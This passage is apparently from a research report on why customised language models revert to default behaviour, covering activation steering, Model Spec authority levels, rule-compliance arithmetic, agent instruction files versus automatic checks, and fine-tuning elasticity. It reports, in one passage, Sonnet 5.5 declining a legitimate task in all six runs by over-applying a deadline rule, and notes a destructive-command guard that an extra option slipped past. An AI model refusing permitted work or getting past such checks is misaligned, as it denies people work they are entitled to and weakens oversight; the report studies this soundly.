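The self-monitoring prompt told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. This made restarts more than four times as common, but the share that led to a better answer stayed at about half. Training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction also made it restart more often, with phrases like "wait, that's not right", but each restart was no more likely to succeed.

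### Does the model detect the steering?

A model that restarts may have detected the interference with its activations, or it may only be responding to its own off-topic text, which became part of its context as it wrote. To test the second explanation, McKenzie and colleagues had the same model continue the beginnings of steered replies with steering turned off. It restarted 7.0% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for steered replies to the same prompts. About 95% of the unsteered restarts led to a better answer, compared with about 50% of the steered ones.

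Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, and steering makes both restarting and recovering harder. The model may also detect the steering itself, but these results can be explained without assuming that it does.

A second control tested whether context anchoring alone could explain why the model stays on topic after restarting, even though the steering continues. Under this explanation, the model follows the example of the on-topic text before it. For 447 cases of recovery, the researchers compared three kinds of continuation, all generated under steering, and scored each for relevance. Text that followed the model's own correction scored 54.5. When the researchers replaced the correction with an equally long on-topic passage written without steering, the continuation scored 30.4. With no on-topic passage, it scored 8.7.

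Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction, from internal processes that the correction sets off, or from both. It could also partly reflect how the researchers chose the cases, because they counted a restart as a recovery only if the answer improved but did not filter the new continuations this way. Rerunning the model from just after each correction would show how much of the difference remains.

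### Back to the default or back to the task?

In this experiment, the models' default behaviour was also what the user requested. Without steering, they answered the question, with average scores between 87.8 and 91.8. A steered model that recovers appears to return to normal behaviour, but it would write much the same thing whether it was returning to its default or to its task.

The other results fit the idea that models were returning to the task better than the idea that they were falling back on their defaults. The off-topic text prompted restarts even without steering, presumably because it did not match the question still in the context. An instruction to stay on track also made restarts much more common. Recovery was most frequent at intermediate steering strengths, while stronger steering led to repetition. If strong pressure drove models back to their defaults, recovery should have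 become more common as the steering increased.

A request that goes against the model's habits would separate the two explanations. For example, an experimenter could ask for an explanation of probability in rhyming Thai verse and steer the model toward body positions. If the model restarted in Thai verse, it would be returning to the task, whereas a restart in ordinary English prose would be a return to its default. The experimenter would first have to check that the model can reliably write such verse without steering.

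The 3.8% figure may also leave out some recoveries, because the judge counted only explicit restarts. The researchers tried another judge that looked for gradual returns to the topic, but it gave much higher scores than a human rater did, so they did not rely on it.

### Steering as a change of prior

Within its useful range, steering can be described as replacing one default with another. In Bigelow and colleagues' account, whose formula appeared earlier, examples in the prompt add evidence for a persona, while steering changes the prior. The account makes three predictions. The probability of the persona's answer should follow an S-shaped curve as the discounted number of examples grows. It should follow another S-shaped curve as steering gets stronger. And the two effects should add up, which makes it possible to calculate how many examples are needed to reach even odds:

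N* = (−(b + aα)/γ)^(1/(1−d))

Here α is the steering strength, b is the prior log odds without steering, d discounts later examples, and a and γ are fitted constants. If b is −4, a is 2, γ is 1 and d is 0.5, the model needs 16 examples to reach even odds without steering. A steering strength of 1 reduces this to 4, and a strength of −1 raises it to 36. Near even odds, a small change in either the steering strength or the number of examples can change the model's behaviour abruptly.

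The predicted and observed numbers of examples correlated at 0.97 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.91 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The formula also worked for Llama 3.1 70B, which needed far fewer examples, and for a task in which the models had to learn swapped labels for financial news. The formula therefore summarises behaviour well at moderate strengths.

But these results don't show that steering literally changes a prior. Because the terms are added, treating steering as a fixed amount of extra evidence would fit the data just as well. Mishra and colleagues also point out that steering can produce internal states that no set of examples could. Steering and examples can therefore have the same effect on the odds while working differently inside the model.

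On this account, moderate steering makes the persona more likely from the start rather than pushing the model back to its original default, so the model needs less evidence to adopt the persona.

### Steering that has little effect

Steering often fails at strengths well below those that cause a breakdown. *Steering off Course*, by Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), tested three methods that earlier studies had tried on only a few models. DoLa is meant to make answers more factual by comparing the last layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer. The other two, function vectors and task vectors, compress examples of a task into a vector, which the researchers insert into the model in place of the examples.

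The results varied widely across up to 36 models from 14 families, and several families showed no improvement even after the researchers searched for the best settings. DoLa raised the original Llama 7B's accuracy on one measure of truthfulness from 26% to 32%, made no difference to Llama 3 8B, and lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2 72B from 44% to 39%. Da Silva and colleagues suggest that DoLa fails because correct and incorrect answers often become more probable at the same layer, so comparing layers doesn't help tell them apart.

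These figures don't apply directly to steering a model towards a persona by adding a difference of averages, because none of these methods does that. But that kind of steering has similar problems. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier findings that such vectors usually work on average but can have no effect, or the opposite effect, on individual prompts. Some behaviours can't be steered at all, and vectors often work less well when the prompt changes. Bigelow and colleagues likewise found no clear effect in Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model.

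How a vector is made also matters. In a test by Xu and colleagues, a vector computed as a difference of averages raised Gemma 2 9B's rate of psychopathic answers only from 50% to 53%, while one they trained for the purpose raised it to 99%.

A steered model that behaves like the default assistant may therefore never have left its default, and should not count as reversion. A developer can check by measuring the behaviour at several steering strengths. If the model doesn't adopt the intended behaviour at any of them, the vector isn't working. If it adopts the behaviour at moderate strengths and returns to its original default at higher ones, that would be reversion, but none of these studies clearly shows this pattern.

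## How far customisation can be relied on

Developers usually customise the models they deploy, for instance with a persona, a language, house rules or further training. A model can revert to its default behaviour despite any of these. Sometimes this is a failure, but sometimes it is deliberate, because the model's maker has decided that deployers may not change certain behaviours.

### What deployers may change

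OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy and instruction has a level of authority, and that the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. A fairly small set of hard rules sits at the top, and neither users nor developers can override them. Most are prohibitions, such as the ban on helping someone make a bomb. A larger set of defaults sits below them. For example, the model normally avoids abusive language, but a user who asks for a roast should generally get one.

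The current version of the Model Spec dates from October 2026, when OpenAI reorganised it around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. OpenAI's version from a year earlier (2025) also separated fixed rules from defaults. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the two versions similar in philosophy and in practice.

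Under this scheme, a deployer should be able to set a harmless persona, a reply language and a house style. Suppose a deployer's pirate character is asked for bomb-making instructions and refuses in the ordinary assistant's voice. The refusal is intended, but the hard rule does not require the model to drop the pirate voice. A deployer who counts failures should therefore record refusals separately from losses of persona.

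Defaults can also change between versions. The October update adjusted some of them and removed much of the detailed guidance on style. A deployer who likes a model's current tone but has never asked for it may lose it when a new model arrives, so it is worth writing down even the behaviour a model already shows.

The Model Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, but they do not always comply. In OpenAI's own tests, compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Although OpenAI has full control over training, even the best of these models failed to comply in 11% of cases. The tests cover personality and tone as well as safety, so they don't measure how often models break hard rules or ignore deployers.

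### Many rules at once

In *Harness-IF*, Claude Opus 4.7 followed 85.9% of all rules and 78.6% of against-prior ones. These rates may be acceptable for a single rule, but most deployers have several. If each of n rules holds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

probability that all hold = pⁿ

| Number of rules | Each holds 85.9% of the time | Each holds 78.6% of the time | Each holds 99% of the time |
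|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 79% | 99% |
| 5 | 47% | 30% | 95% |
| 10 | 22% | 9% | 90% |
| 30 | 1% | under 0.1% | 74% |

A deployer who wants all ten rules to hold 90% of the time therefore needs each one to hold about 99% of the time. A rule can only be broken on tasks where it applies, which helps a little. If only six of the ten rules apply to a task, the first figure for ten rules rises from 22% to 40%.

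Real rules are not independent, mainly because one cause can break many of them. When the software behind the agent Paul dropped part of the system prompt, every instruction in that part disappeared at once. If failures cluster in the same sessions, more sessions have none than the formula predicts.

Suppose that in 80% of sessions the model follows each rule 95% of the time. In the other 20%, perhaps because they are very long or in a rare language, it follows each rule only 49.5% of the time. The average is still 85.9%, but all ten rules hold in about 48% of sessions instead of 22%. In general, if q is the rate within a session, the average of q¹⁰ is never lower than the tenth power of the average q. The share of sessions in which all ten rules hold could be at most 85.9%, if the rules always held or failed together.

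This offers little reassurance to a deployer who worries about unusual conditions. In this example, a fifth of sessions are difficult, and all ten rules hold in fewer than one in a thousand of them. The overall average does not show this.

In other cases, the model follows all its rules together less often than the formula predicts. Two rules may conflict, such as a 100-word limit on replies and a requirement to include every legal risk. If the model can follow only one of them at a time and chooses each half the time, it never follows both, whereas the formula predicts 25%. Rules also differ in difficulty. If the model follows nine rules 95% of the time and the tenth only 4% of the time, the average is again 85.9%, but it follows all ten only 2.5% of the time. Improving compliance with the tenth rule would help more than improving compliance with all the others.

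Kimi K3's formatting corrections in *ReFormBench* were nearly independent of each other, but those results came from single replies. In a long session, a single cause such as a lost prompt is more likely to make several rules fail together, so 22% is probably too low an estimate of the chance that all ten rules are followed, if they are compatible and similarly difficult.

### Written rules and automatic checks

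Developers who use coding agents often respond to a failure by adding a rule to a file, commonly called AGENTS.md, that the agent reads at the start of each session. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) tracks one such set of rules for six weeks in a personal collection of notes and scripts that three agent tools edited daily. The rules grew from 4,921 words to 15,122, despite a manual trim that removed about a third of the text.

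Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites an experiment with 1,650 sessions that found the length of an instruction file had no significant effect on how well agents followed it. But even if agents follow each rule just as reliably in a longer file, every added rule is another one they can break.

Of 118 recorded failures, 23 led to a new or edited written rule and 38 to a fix in code, such as a program that checks the agent's changes and rejects faulty ones. To find out whether such fixes still mattered, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi restored the files to their state just before a fix and gave an agent the original task again, three times with the fix and three times without it. The table shows four of these comparisons.

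| Failure | Fix | Model | Failed without the fix | Failed with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving outdated counts in the documentation | Automatic check | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that a later one reversed | Written rule | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Overestimating how long a task will take | Written rule | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
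| Submitting a cover letter with a long dash | Automatic check | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The check on outdated counts blocked the agent's changes and printed the faulty lines with the correct number, and the agent then corrected them. The written rule on time estimates made no difference. The rule about reversed decisions may once have been useful, but Sonnet 5.5 did not need it. Someone who tested only with the rule would have seen three clean runs and might have credited the rule.

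The dash test comes closest to showing a habit overriding an instruction. Every run included a written ban on long dashes, yet the two older Sonnet models used one in 2 of 12 letters. One of these letters went through with its dash because there was no check in place, while the other was rejected by the check and the agent removed the dash. Sonnet 5.5 used none in six letters. Nobody measured how often these models would have used long dashes without the ban, so the test doesn't show how much difference the ban made.

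Models can also follow written rules too readily. One rule required agents to put off inessential work when a deadline was close. During the replays, the computer's clock made deadlines in the restored files look imminent, and Sonnet 5.5 declined the time-estimate task in all six runs. A model would normally attempt the task, so the unusual conditions strengthened the effect of a custom instruction instead of weakening it.

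With so few runs, even the clearest result in the table could be due to chance. Its one-sided p-value is 0.10, meaning a difference at least this large would appear about one time in ten if the check had no effect. The same person also wrote the rules, chose the tests and settled disagreements over how to classify failures. But Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a separate study in which turning written instructions into automatic checks raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%, so automatic checks probably do work better than written instructions.

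A check can enforce only what a program can recognise. In the same collection of files, a guard against a destructive command failed to block the command when it included an extra option, and blocked a harmless edit that quoted a forbidden command. In a chat service, language-identification software could hold back a reply in the wrong language, but no simple program can tell whether a reply sounds like a patient museum guide.

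### What further training can undo

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the customisation does not depend on an instruction that software might omit, but later training can still undo it. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, a property the paper calls elasticity.

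Their argument treats training as data compression, because a model that predicts a text well can also be used to compress it well. A model of limited size can't fit all its data perfectly, and it does best overall by favouring the largest dataset. Suppose it has learned from a large pretraining set and a much smaller fine-tuning set, and then a small amount of new data disturbs it. Under the paper's assumptions:

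change in fit to fine-tuning data ≈ c · k · change in fit to pretraining data

Here k is the size of the pretraining set divided by the size of the fine-tuning set, and c is a constant. If k is 10,000, the fit to the fine-tuning data changes thousands of times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data, unless c is very small. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches more.

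The proof assumes that the model fits all the datasets together. In practice, developers train on one dataset after another, and the newest data has the last influence. The proof also assumes that the datasets, though their contents may differ, all spread probability over possible texts in the same pattern, a Pareto distribution. It therefore gives a reason to look for elasticity but does not establish it in real models.

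The first experiment tested whether moving back toward the pretrained state is easier than moving away from it. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models and saved three versions of each during training. They then trained earlier versions on the outputs of later ones, and later versions on the outputs of earlier ones. Moving back, by training later versions on earlier outputs, gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096. But the two directions used different texts, so the loss may have been lower because the earlier versions wrote text that was easier to predict.

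In the second experiment, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Their scores for positivity or safety fell quickly and then levelled off. Models first trained on more positive reviews or safe answers started higher and fell faster. Scores also fell faster at first and more slowly later in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

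Ji and colleagues infer from the scores that the models levelled off near their pretrained state. But the second round trained the models to do the opposite of the first, so the scores would be expected to fall anyway. The models with the most positive training also ended up lower than the others, whereas a simple return to a shared starting point would have brought them all to the same level.

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) repeated this kind of test on newer base models, with 8,192 examples in each round. Scores quickly returned to their starting level however long the first round had lasted. In the reverse direction, models trained on harmful advice soon recovered when trained on good advice. Fine-tuned behaviour, whether good or bad, therefore seems generally easy to reverse.

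In a variation more relevant to deployers, Huang and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests, then trained them on ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. The models still became less safe, and those that had learned one fixed refusal sentence did so faster than those that had learned to refuse in ten styles. This is better evidence of a pull toward earlier behaviour, because the second round of training didn't directly discourage refusing. However, the assistant complies in almost all ordinary instruction data, so this training may have taught compliance indirectly.

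Huang and colleagues also found that models did not fully return to their earlier state. They measured the log probability per token that a model gave to the safe answers from its first round of training. In one run, this was −1.376 for the base model. After a second round returned the safety score to its starting level, it was −1.152 if the first round had lasted 128 steps and −1.041 if it had lasted 1,024. The second round might itself have raised these numbers, so the difference between the shorter and longer first rounds is better evidence. Models also relearned the lost behaviour faster than they had first learned it. A customised model that behaves like the original may therefore still retain some effect of the customisation.

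*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues that models return most strongly to their dominant behaviour when trained on examples where their own predictions differ most from the target. A deployer could look for such examples before a new round of training.

The elasticity experiments started from base models, so the state before fine-tuning was also the pretrained state. Most deployers start from a model already trained as an assistant. If their fine-tuning wears off, the model might return to the default assistant or to something closer to the base model, and these experiments can't show which.

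Further training can also damage something it was not meant to change. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) retrained a Llama 8B model whose refusals had been removed, so that it would refuse harmful requests. They then measured how often it replied in the language of the question.

| Language of the question | Before retraining | After English-only retraining |
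|---|---|---|
| German | 88.1% | 44.6% |
| Slovenian | 87.1% | 43.7% |
| Czech | 82.1% | 40.8% |
| Slovak | 73.8% | 23.4% |

A 70-billion-parameter version stayed near 100%, so training in English does not always have this effect. English is not the whole explanation either. When Krasnodębska and colleagues retrained the smaller model on equal amounts of data in 12 languages, its average across those languages fell to about 68%, the same as with English alone, and French dropped from 97.9% to 22.3%. In the Command R experiment, by contrast, adding other languages to the training data had solved the problem. A deployer should therefore test every language in use after each round of training, even if the training data covers them all.

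### Testing a customised model

The following procedure helps a deployer find out whether a customisation works and what the model does when it fails.

1. Withhold the instruction and keep everything else the same. This measures the default. If the model already behaves as required, later successes are no evidence that the instruction works. For fine-tuning, run the original model on the same tasks.
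2. Restore the instruction and test rare inputs as well as ordinary ones. These should include less common languages, messages that mix languages, unfamiliar subjects, and questions that closely resemble a famous one but differ in a decisive detail.
3. Repeat the tests late in conversations as long as the longest that users are likely to have. Let the model continue from its own replies, because well-behaved replies from another source can serve as examples. Include both routine tasks and personal exchanges, which affected personas differently.
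4. Check identity and language directly. Ask the model who it is, since agents that had lost the Paul persona could seem normal until someone asked. Run language-identification software on the whole output, including tool calls and the short remarks around them.
5. Send the instructions again on every turn, and log the complete prompt to confirm that they arrive, especially when a session resumes. This prevented the loss of Paul's persona. It protects against missing instructions more than against fading ones, as even full persona reminders only partly slowed the drift in long conversations.

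When a test fails, comparing the reply with the output from the first step shows whether the model returned to its default. If the model writes English without the instruction, a failed reply in English fits that explanation. A reply in the language of an earlier message suggests that the model copied from the context, which would need a different fix.

The number of runs determines how much a clean result is worth. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is:

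p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Three test runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. Thirty such runs lower this limit to about 10%, and 300 lower it to about 1%. The limit applies only to conditions like those in the test, so 300 short English chats would not show how often the model fails at the fortieth turn of a conversation in Slovak.

Deployers need to repeat the tests for each new model version, because both the defaults and how strongly instructions affect the model may have changed. They can use the same tests to find rules they no longer need. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's 30 runs on Sonnet 5.5 took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so 300 similar runs would cost around $36.
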